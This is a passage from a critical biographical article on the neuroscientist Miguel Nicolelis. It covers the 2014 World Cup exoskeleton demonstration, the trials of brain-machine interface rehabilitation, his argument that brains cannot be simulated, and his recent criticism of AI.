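1. The patient imagined moving one arm. A computer compared the signals from 16 electrodes with patterns it had learned from that patient and selected a command.
2. The patient tensed a muscle in one upper arm to confirm the choice.
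3. The patient tensed the same muscle in the other arm to start the movement.
4. The robot carried out the steps or the kick with its hydraulic joints.

The two muscle signals kept the legs from moving by mistake when the computer misread the EEG. They also meant that brain activity alone could not set the robot moving. (Shokur and colleagues say the muscle was the biceps, while the team's 2016 paper says the triceps.)

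After about six months of training, the arm method was replaced by one in which patients imagined moving their own left or right leg, and each detected attempt triggered one step. The training took place during 2014, so the kick in June probably used the arm method, which included a kick command. The man who made the kick more likely imagined moving an arm and then tensed his arm muscles, although Duke Today reported that he concentrated and thought "Kick".

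The suit also gave the wearer touch feedback. When a foot touched the ground or a knee bent, small motors vibrated on the forearm, where the patients still had normal feeling. Nicolelis told Duke Today that without this signal patients felt as if they were floating, which frightened them. After a few minutes with it, he said, they had the illusion of feeling their own feet. He called the importance of touch feedback the project's biggest discovery.

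### Why EEG, and what the critics expected

Nicolelis had planned for years to use implanted electrodes in patients, but the project used EEG instead. Alan Rudolph, the project's manager, cited the deadlines and the difficulty of arranging surgery. Nicolelis said that the results achieved with implants did not justify the risk. Both explanations may be true, but the team had only 17 months to prepare the stadium demonstration from scratch, which alone would have been reason enough to choose EEG.

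Antonio Regalado set out the case against the demonstration in an April 2014 MIT Technology Review article. Climateer Investing's *World Cup Mind-Control Demo Faces Deadlines, Critics* (2014) reproduces its opening. At least three other groups had already reported EEG-controlled exoskeletons. In all of them, the wearer did little more than send a start or stop signal, and the machine followed a preset path while helpers assisted with balance. Andrew Schwartz, who works on brain-controlled prostheses at the University of Pittsburgh, expected "fancy robotics, not brain control" and asked what would happen if a gust moved the ball three centimetres just before the kick.

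In MD+DI's *World Cup to Open with Mind-Controlled Exoskeleton Kick* (2014), Rudolph answered that the team knew the limitations of EEG and had decided to show what could be done with it, using signals from the body as well as the brain. This was a fair description of the control system, but he also largely conceded Schwartz's point, because a wearer who can only select "kick" cannot aim at a ball that has moved.

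Alberto Cliquet Júnior, a professor of orthopaedics at the University of Campinas, welcomed the attention to paraplegics but called the demonstration a show without great scientific advances. In comments that Unicamp (2014) reproduced after the event, he said the suit weighed 70 kg and that a fall could cause serious injury because people with spinal injuries often have fragile bones. EPFL, however, gives the weight as 60 pounds (27 kg).

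### The kick

The Brazilian government's World Cup website had promised that a paralysed person would get up from a wheelchair, walk about 25 metres on the pitch and make the first kick. On the eve of the ceremony, Popular Science's *Human In Robotic Exoskeleton To Kick Off The World Cup* (2014) predicted that the person would take several steps and shoot a ball into a goal. According to the article, Nicolelis saw the kick as a signal that wheelchairs would soon become obsolete.

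Juliano Pinto, 29, who had lost all movement and feeling below mid-chest in a car accident, took the kick on 12 June. AFP's *World Cup robo-suit team dismiss underwhelmed critics* (2014) describes him standing in the suit with a handler on each side and tapping a ball on a small red ramp. It took about three seconds. Duke Today reported that his right leg bent back about 30 degrees and swung forward, and the ball rolled several feet.

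Many viewers missed the demonstration or were disappointed by it. Nicolelis wrote on Twitter that FIFA had to answer for editing that kept it from being shown in full. But Caroline Devide, of the project's communications team, then told AFP that the broadcast had shown all of it. "It was just the kick," she said, and Pinto "didn't take any steps". Her statement contradicts Yeager's report in *Exoskeleton helps paraplegic kick off World Cup* that the suit had allowed its wearer to take a step.

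Nicolelis made a narrower complaint to Duke Today that October. Nobody had introduced Pinto to the crowd or the television audience, he said, and the broadcast had cut to him too late instead of giving him the planned 30 seconds. This would explain why so many people missed the kick, but not why the 25-metre walk never took place.

Mara Gabrilli, a tetraplegic member of Brazil's Congress, said that Nicolelis "didn't deliver what he promised and misled tons of patients". In an interview, Pinto called the experience "extraordinary" and said that the exoskeleton had brought back the movements he had lost. Nicolelis posted a link to the interview and commented that this was the opinion that counted. He also recalled Pinto tearfully telling him that he had felt the ball. Pinto's account is good evidence of what the suit meant to him. Gabrilli, however, was talking about patients who had heard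 they would see a man walk, and the record supports her on that point.

According to Duke Today, all eight patients had learned to walk in the suit in the laboratory, so the suit could do more than the audience saw. Pinto was chosen to take the kick because he had become the most skilled at using it.

### Unexpected recovery

The project's main clinical result came from the training. Donati, Shokur and colleagues (2016) followed the eight patients for 12 months and reported the results in *Long-Term Training with a Brain-Machine Interface-Based Gait Protocol*. The training was meant to help the patients walk in the exoskeleton, and the team did not expect their bodies to recover.

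The patients had lived with their injuries for 3 to 13 years. Seven had complete injuries, graded A on the American Spinal Injury Association scale, with no sensation or voluntary movement in the lowest segments of the spinal cord. The eighth had a grade B injury, with some sensation there but no useful movement. Patients with grade C injuries have some voluntary movement below the injury, but most of their key muscles are too weak to move a limb against gravity.

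There were six kinds of training:

- controlling a walking figure in virtual reality with EEG, while seated
- the same task while standing in a support
- walking on a treadmill in a robotic frame that carried part of the patient's weight
- walking along an overhead track with similar support
- walking on the treadmill with the robotic frame under EEG control
- walking in the exoskeleton under EEG control

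The patients took part in 2,052 sessions, totaling 1,958 hours. Those totals also include ordinary physiotherapy, medical checks, measurements and meetings with a psychologist. Shokur and colleagues later published monthly averages that work out to roughly 270 BMI sessions and 140 sessions of other walking training for the whole group that year.

After 10 months, patients could feel a pinprick, though often in an altered way, an average of about five skin segments lower on the body than before (a segment is the strip of skin served by one spinal nerve). Touch improved by one or two segments, and sensitivity to temperature did not improve significantly. By the seventh month, every patient could voluntarily contract at least one muscle below the injury. The gains were largest around the hips but modest even there. The main buttock muscle reached an average of about 1.5 on a scale from 0 to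 5, where 1 is a visible contraction and 2 is movement that doesn't have to overcome gravity.

After 10 months, one patient who had been unable to stand even with braces could walk with braces, a walker and a therapist's help. IEEE EMBS, an engineering society, reported that the participants were nowhere near walking unassisted.

Four of the eight patients moved up to grade C. The paper's abstract says that half the patients were upgraded to an incomplete injury. This slightly overstates the result, because one of the four started at grade B, which the paper classifies as incomplete. Three of the seven patients with complete injuries moved to the incomplete category.

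Those three are still hard to explain by chance. In a survey the paper cites, only about 2 per cent of patients with complete injuries rose to grade C or better between one and five years after the injury. If each patient had a 2 per cent chance, three or more would improve that much in about one of every 3,800 groups of seven.

An injury graded as complete may still improve because the grade is based on what a doctor finds in an examination, and some nerve fibres may survive without producing any movement or sensation. Donati and colleagues cite post-mortem work in which about 60 per cent of patients with such injuries still had between 2 and 27 per cent of the cord's white matter, the tissue that carries long nerve fibres. They propose that the training reactivated the leg areas of the brain and brought these fibres back into use. EEG signals linked to imagined leg movement became more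 common over the year, which fits the proposal, but months of practice at imagining leg movements might well have produced the same change without any recovery in the spinal cord.

The study by Donati and colleagues had no control group, so it cannot show how much the BMI contributed to the patients' recovery. The patients also spent a year standing, walking, exercising and working with an attentive team, and the effect of all this cannot be separated from the effect of the EEG control. Donati and colleagues argue that the BMI was essential, because earlier rehabilitation, which for six of the patients included walking practice, had brought no such recovery. They add that another group's patients had not improved after 80 sessions of treadmill training.

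### After 28 months

Seven of the patients continued, and all seven had reached grade C by the end of 28 months. Shokur and colleagues report that these patients' leg muscle scores had risen from zero to an average of 7.2 out of 50. The eighth patient, who had left after a year, kept most of the gains in sensation but lost part of the gain in movement and stayed at grade A.

Some of the most useful changes were in bladder and bowel control. The number of patients who could sense a full bladder rose from one of seven to six, and the number who could hold back urination rose from none to four. Five had regained voluntary control of defecation by the end. Most of these results come from questionnaires, although a doctor's examination also found voluntary contraction of the anal sphincter in five patients, up from none. One patient developed moderate thigh pain as sensation returned.

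The paper also examines which part of the training was responsible for the improvement. Improvement in movement correlated more strongly with hours of BMI training (0.34) than with hours of other walking training (0.17), and only the first correlation was statistically significant. Both are weak and based on repeated measurements of the same eight people. For the sense of pain, the correlations were almost equal, at 0.29 and 0.23 respectively.

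The paper's training table also shows that the patients averaged close to zero BMI sessions a month in the last six months. Over the same period, the number who could hold back urination rose from one to four. The earlier sessions may have had delayed effects, but continued physical training explains the improvement at least as well.

### Four patients against four

In *Training with noninvasive brain–machine interface, tactile feedback, and locomotion to enhance neurological recovery* (2022), Nicolelis, Alho and colleagues finally compared training with and without the BMI. They randomly assigned eight men with complete injuries to two groups of four. Both groups did the same walking training, in two blocks of about 14 weeks. One group also spent one session a week making a virtual figure walk by imagining leg movements, with vibration on the forearms as feedback. The examiners did not know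 which group each patient was in.

| Change by the end of training | Walking only | Walking and BMI |
|---|---|---|
| Leg muscle score (out of 50) | +2.5 | +3.5 |
| Pinprick score | +3.75 | +4.75 |
| Light touch score | +4.75 | +9.5 |
| Patients who reached grade C | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 |

The BMI group did better on every line. But even if the BMI made no difference and four of the eight patients were going to reach grade C anyway, random assignment would put at least three of those four in the BMI group about a quarter of the time.

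The individual muscle scores make the comparison look even weaker. The BMI patients gained 4, 4, 4 and 2 points, and the walking-only patients gained 4, 4, 2 and 0. The man who gained nothing had an unstable ankle and missed some of the training on the overhead track. Without him, the walking-only group's average is 3.3, almost the same as the BMI group's 3.5. The difference in light touch is larger and more interesting, but the BMI group started with higher scores.

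Another result makes it less clear that brain control drove the recovery. One of the four BMI patients never controlled the virtual figure significantly better than chance, but his muscle score rose as much as anyone's in the trial. Imagining the movements may have helped him even when the computer failed to read them. The patients also knew which training they were getting, so extra motivation could have contributed. Nicolelis and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend that future trials include a sham BMI group, whose patients would go through the same routine without real control.

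The trial was too small to reliably estimate what the BMI adds, but it can show that the training is practical and help researchers plan a larger trial. Nobody dropped out or came to harm. The trial's clearest finding counts against the earlier argument that walking training alone does not produce recovery, since one patient reached grade C with walking training alone. No gain in either group was large enough to improve walking.

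### Surgery or no surgery

Nicolelis has since criticised Neuralink, Elon Musk's brain implant company, and believes that most patients will not want brain surgery. Gert-Jan Oskam, a paralysed man, walks with the help of implants that link his brain to his spinal cord, but surgeons had to remove one of his brain implants after about six months because of an infection, according to an article from the Duke Institute for Brain Sciences. The institute adds that the need for open brain surgery might put some patients off.

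But implants have advanced since he chose EEG for the World Cup. In 2019 a man from Lyon, paralysed from the shoulders down, walked in a laboratory exoskeleton and moved its arms using two implants with 64 electrodes each, according to MIT Technology Review's *A brain-controlled exoskeleton has let a paralyzed man walk in the lab*. The European Commission reports that in ReverseParalysis, a project completed in 2025, two people with complete spinal cord injuries regained the ability to stand and walk, and two others recovered movement in their arms and hands. The Commission funded the project, and four patients are very few, but standing and walking are much larger gains than any in the 2022 trial.

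A newer interface for robotic legs also provides the touch feedback that Nicolelis considered so important, but sends it straight to the brain. It uses electrodes on the brain's surface, in the deep groove between its two halves, where the leg areas lie. The Keck School of Medicine of USC says that in its first full test, the interface was about 92 per cent accurate both at reading step signals and at delivering an artificial sensation of walking. UC Irvine, which led the study, reports that the participant felt the correct leg step in all 10 runs and that there were no adverse events.

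Nicolelis may be right that most patients would refuse an operation today. Their answer will probably depend on what surgeons can offer, because someone who would refuse brain surgery that gained them only a few points on a muscle scale might accept it to stand and walk.

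## Books, honors and public statements on brains and AI

Nicolelis has presented his ideas to general readers in four non-fiction books, one co-written, and a novel. The first, *Beyond Boundaries* (2011), describes the animal experiments and the future he expected them to lead to. In *What Is Thinking?*, an extract from the book, he recalls a crowd of political protesters and says it taught him most of the principles he then studied for 25 years. A chant comes from the whole crowd, and he later listened for something similar in large populations of neurons. He suggests that most neuroscientists in the mid-1980s studied only single neurons because physicists and molecular biologists had succeeded by breaking things into their smallest parts.

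In the book, Nicolelis writes of "liberating" the brain from the body, and his publisher, Macmillan, invites readers to imagine driving cars and talking to one another just by thinking. He also predicts that a device the size of a pacemaker will read paralysed patients' brain activity and use it to move a wearable robot as thin as fabric. The suit he showed at the World Cup three years later was far heavier.

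### Why no computer could simulate a brain

In *The Relativistic Brain* (2015), Nicolelis and the mathematician Ronald Cicurel argue that no Turing machine can simulate a human brain. A Turing machine is an imaginary device that follows fixed rules to read and write symbols, one at a time, on an endless paper tape. Given enough time, it can run any program an ordinary computer can. The roboticist Rodney Brooks explains in *Avoid the cerebral blind alley* that the mathematician Alan Turing based the machine on a person calculating with pencil and paper.

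In *What is computational neuroscience?*, Brette defines a computable function as one that a Turing machine can calculate. Some functions are not computable. For example, no program can determine for every possible program whether it will eventually stop or run forever.

Pacífico and Dantas (2023), who reviewed the book for a medical school's journal in Olinda, Brazil, describe a theory in which the brain is partly digital and partly analog. The argument runs roughly as follows:

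1. Neurons send spikes, which are either present or absent, like the ones and zeros in a digital computer.
2. The brain's abilities come from huge networks of neurons working together. Their activity also produces electromagnetic fields, which vary smoothly and affect how the brain works.
3. No Turing machine can compute how these fields arise or what effects they have.
4. A digital computer can compute only what a Turing machine can, so it cannot simulate a whole brain.

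Step 2 extends Nicolelis's view of neuronal ensembles well beyond his experiments, which did not test whether the brain works through electromagnetic fields. His monkey experiments relied on computers to decode the neurons' activity. Predicting a monkey's grip is far easier than simulating its brain, but the decoders' success shows that a computer can capture part of what an ensemble does.

Nicolelis added an argument from evolution when Miles interviewed him in 2015. He said that brains came from a long series of chance events with no blueprint, and that nobody can reverse engineer something that wasn't built. This is unconvincing, because nobody designed the heart either, yet engineers have worked out how it pumps and built machines that can take over from it. Evolution might never produce the human brain again, but researchers who want to copy one have billions of examples to study.

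#### Unpredictable or uncomputable?

The main objection, which is to step 3, is that a process can be computable and still be unpredictable. Nicolelis told Miles that the brain is like the weather or the stock market, whose behaviour diverges from the equations people use to predict it. A University of Washington course slide, *Some questions*, raises the objection to this kind of reasoning with the same example of the weather, which may be Turing computable even though we cannot predict it. The slide is about brains and computers in general and does not mention Nicolelis.

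Small errors in a weather simulation grow, so after a few weeks the simulated storms no longer match the real ones, though they still behave like storms. A simulated brain might likewise soon stop matching the person it was copied from but still work as a brain.

The smoothness of the fields is not much of an obstacle either. Engineers routinely simulate electromagnetic fields on digital computers and can refine the approximation when needed. Neurons are noisy, so the brain probably can't reliably use details much smaller than the noise.

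Nicolelis answers that people misuse the Church-Turing thesis, the principle that a Turing machine can carry out any step-by-step calculation. He told Miles that it was never meant to apply to the natural world and that some natural phenomena are not computable. He has a point about the thesis, which concerns calculation and does not prove that every physical process is computable. Brooks has a related worry, that Turing's definition deals with functions of whole numbers, whereas an animal responds to and changes its surroundings over long periods.

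But to show that simulation is impossible, Nicolelis and Cicurel need to identify something the brain does that is uncomputable, and the existence of uncomputable functions in mathematics is not enough. The book does not establish this, so the Nicolelis Lab website goes too far in saying that it "refutes" the possibility of simulation.

Danaylov (2015), in *The Singularity Isn't Near and the Brain Can't Be Simulated*, reports that the authors made 23 predictions that could prove their theory wrong. Pacífico and Dantas call the book elegant and accessible and say that the theory needs extensive experiments. Their review is favourable, but it mostly summarises the argument and does not examine whether the fields are uncomputable.

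The book also criticized the Human Brain Project, which the European Union had set up in 2013 with a billion euros to model the brain in a supercomputer. Many other neuroscientists called this unrealistic because too little was known about how the brain works. *Miguel Nicolelis and Ronald Cicurel on the Human Mind* (2016), a blog post about a discussion between the two men, notes that they also doubted the grander aims of the BRAIN Initiative in the United States. Pacífico and Dantas describe Cicurel as a founder of Blue Brain, a similar attempt to build a synthetic brain by reverse engineering.

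Nicolelis's claim that the project promised too much was much better supported than his claim that nobody could ever succeed. Winfried Denk, a Max Planck director who invented a brain-mapping technique, was more optimistic. According to Miles, he thought a method for making a digital replica of a person's mind might exist in about 40 years.

### The later books

*Made in Macaíba* (2016) is a history of the institute near Natal, which its subtitle calls a "scientific-social utopia". The publisher presents it as a lesson in entrepreneurship from a man who still believes in Brazil, and says that his brain research campus transformed a poor community. The book is a founder's account of an unfinished project. The research centre moved into its headquarters in Macaíba about two years after publication.

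*The True Creator of Everything* (2020) returns to the brain and gives it a much larger role. Nicolelis wants to put it at the centre of what he calls the human universe. The art historian Ernst Gombrich began *The Story of Art* by saying that there is really no such thing as art, only artists. In the Portuguese edition of his own book, *O Verdadeiro Criador de Tudo* (2024), Nicolelis writes that with a few words changed, Gombrich's remarks could open a book on physics or anything else the human mind has produced.

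He means that people know the world only through a model the brain builds. According to Brasil de Fato, a Brazilian news site, he holds that the universe offers the mind information and potential but no meaning. The brain starts building its model before birth and keeps adjusting it to experience. Over human history, it has also created the abstractions that civilisation depends on.

The book's thesis is plausible as a claim about human knowledge and culture but not as a claim about the universe itself. Few scientists would deny that brains produce theories, or that perception depends on an internal model, but the title goes further. Brains created the theory of gravity, but planets were orbiting stars long before there were any brains, and the theory succeeds because it fits how they move.

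His first novel, *Nada mais será como antes* ("Nothing will be the same again"), came out in 2024. In it, a mathematician and his niece, a neuroscientist, face a catastrophe that could destroy the world's electronic and digital civilisation. They also uncover a conspiracy to control people's minds, according to the Santos Dumont Institute's *Autograph session with Miguel Nicolelis in Natal takes place on August 18th* (2025). The plot resembles his comments about technology companies in interviews. In June 2026 he was already discussing ideas from another book, on AI and the concentration of power.

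### "Neither intelligent nor artificial"

On 1 September 2026, at a conference in São Paulo, Nicolelis called AI "NiNa", from the Portuguese for "neither intelligent nor artificial". Terra's *Nem inteligente, nem artificial* (2026) reports that he said the brain is not, never was and never will be a computer. He explained that the brain works with organic matter and that everything it comes into contact with changes its microscopic structure.

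Whether Nicolelis is right about the brain depends partly on what "computer" means. A brain is not a computer if the word means a manufactured machine that runs programs, but some researchers use it for any physical system that computes, and a brain may well fit that definition. Changing with experience doesn't fully separate brains from AI either, because training changes the numbers inside an AI model, although most models stop changing when training ends.

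Nicolelis has claimed that no computer can simulate a brain, and that AI systems are not intelligent, or not useful. These claims need separate evidence. Even if the first is true, AI systems may still be intelligent and useful, because a program can solve a problem without working the way a brain does.

In his 2015 interview with Miles, Nicolelis predicted that text composed by a computer would have no subtleties, metaphors or irony, and that a computer given the same situation would always produce the same answer. Both predictions have since proved wrong. Language models write metaphors and irony on request, and they often answer the same question differently because they usually choose their words partly at random.

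He was more careful in a 2023 interview with Folha, a Brazilian newspaper. According to Folha, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton had described models like ChatGPT as ten times more intelligent than a human because they write fast and know many languages. Nicolelis called this absurd and said that a tortoise is extremely intelligent, just slow. He is right that speed alone is a poor measure of intelligence, but that doesn't establish how intelligent the models are.

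By August 2026, Nicolelis was criticizing AI much more broadly. In Terra's *Miguel Nicolelis reflete sobre impacto real da IA* (2026), he called AI a mirage and said it makes no difference to an ordinary person's life. He also said AI is "building a future without a future" because it is based on what has already happened.

Two mathematical results from earlier that year are hard to reconcile with this. In May, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026) that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof. By July, a counterexample found with the AI model Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra, is false in three or more dimensions. The mathematician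 Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find it.

The models learned from existing mathematics, as human mathematicians do, and then produced results nobody had before. If Nicolelis reserves the word "intelligence" for living organisms, as his remarks about organic matter suggest, no such result could change his mind. In that case, he calls AI "not intelligent" because of how he defines the word, and we can learn very little from that about what AI can do.

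The results are not evidence for or against his claim about simulating brains, because neither model simulated a brain and solving a problem in geometry or algebra does not show whether the brain's electromagnetic fields are computable.

#### Costs, jobs and power

Mathematical proofs also do little to show that AI matters to ordinary people. Nicolelis's own complaints are better evidence. He told Terra that human work in journalism, illustration, graphic arts and audiovisual production is disappearing, and that heavy use of AI harms attention, creativity and memory. If he is right, AI considerably affects ordinary people's lives. He may mean that it doesn't benefit them, which is a different and more defensible claim.

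He supports his economic argument with American research that found no financial gain at most companies that tried AI, but Terra does not name the studies. He also says AI costs more than the employees it replaced. This may be true at some companies, but AI can do a job well and still lose a company money.

His concerns about effects on the mind are plausible, but his evidence for them is less direct. In 2015 he cited research showing that part of the hippocampus, a brain area important for memory, is larger in London taxi drivers, who have to memorise the city's streets. He warned that drivers who rely on satellite navigation would miss this growth. The research suggests that demanding practice can change the brain, but it does not show that using AI makes a person's memory waste away within six months, a possibility he raised with Terra.

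In November 2025 Nicolelis predicted that the AI bubble was about to burst (Santos, 2025, *Nvidia representa 16% do PIB americano*). The headline's claim that the chip company Nvidia represents 16 per cent of US GDP is misleading. The figure is roughly Nvidia's stock market value divided by annual US output, but market value is not output, and Nvidia's sales are a far smaller share of the economy. In August 2026 Nicolelis was still complaining that AI companies depended on raising their valuations, so the crash had not come as soon as he expected.

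Nicolelis also criticizes AI on political grounds that would apply even if the technology were useful. Brasil 247's *Nicolelis alerta para riscos da IA e critica data centers no Brasil* (2026) reports his view that the problem lies partly in the tools and partly in AI companies' business model and ideology. He says they want governments and individuals to depend on private platforms and spread the myth that this future is irreversible. In Santos (2026), *A democracia representativa está morrendo no mundo todo*, he accuses AI's "overlords" of exploiting young people's loss of faith in politics to set up a "global technocratic monarchy".

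It is reasonable to worry about depending on a few companies, and the worry is more serious if their systems work well. The claim of a monarchy is about the companies' intentions, and would need evidence that they share a plan.

Nicolelis says he is not against technology. He told Terra that he had used and developed technologies himself, including early artificial neural networks. His laboratory tested a neural network as a decoder in the 2003 monkey experiments. He objects to the idea that people have no choice about AI, and asks whether anyone has the right to ruin the planet to summarise a scientific paper faster.

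### The COVID-19 pandemic

During the pandemic, Nicolelis helped lead the scientific committee that advised the state governors of Brazil's north-east, and he became a prominent critic of the federal government. In April 2021, Revista Fórum quoted him as saying that scientists abroad had expected Brazil to be a model for handling the pandemic but had seen the opposite. He blamed President Jair Bolsonaro, whom he called the biggest denialist on the planet. In May he urged health authorities to trace all contacts of people infected with a new strain, and in June he warned that the country could not withstand a third wave if the mismanagement continued.

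### Honors

Nicolelis's main honors come from scientific bodies, research funders and magazines:

| Year | Honor | Awarding body |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Scientific American 50 | *Scientific American* |
| 2009 | Neuronal Plasticity Prize | Fondation IPSEN |
| 2010 | Director's Pioneer Award | US National Institutes of Health |
| 2011 | Membership, by appointment of Pope Benedict XVI | Pontifical Academy of Sciences |
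| 2015 | Leading Global Thinker | *Foreign Policy* |
| 2017 | Daniel E. Noble Award for Emerging Technologies | IEEE, an engineering society |

The Pioneer Award supported his continuing research on BMIs. DARPA, the US military's research agency, has also twice given him its Award for Sustained Excellence by a Performer, according to a biography from Falling Walls, a science conference in Berlin. A "performer" is a researcher or company that DARPA pays to do research.

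Macmillan's author page says that *Scientific American* named Nicolelis "one of the twenty most influential scientists in the world". Pacífico and Dantas give a more modest version, that he was among the top twenty in his field. His inclusion in the magazine's 2004 list was a distinction, but the list does not support either claim. It had 50 places, and Falling Walls describes it as a list of technology leaders in America.
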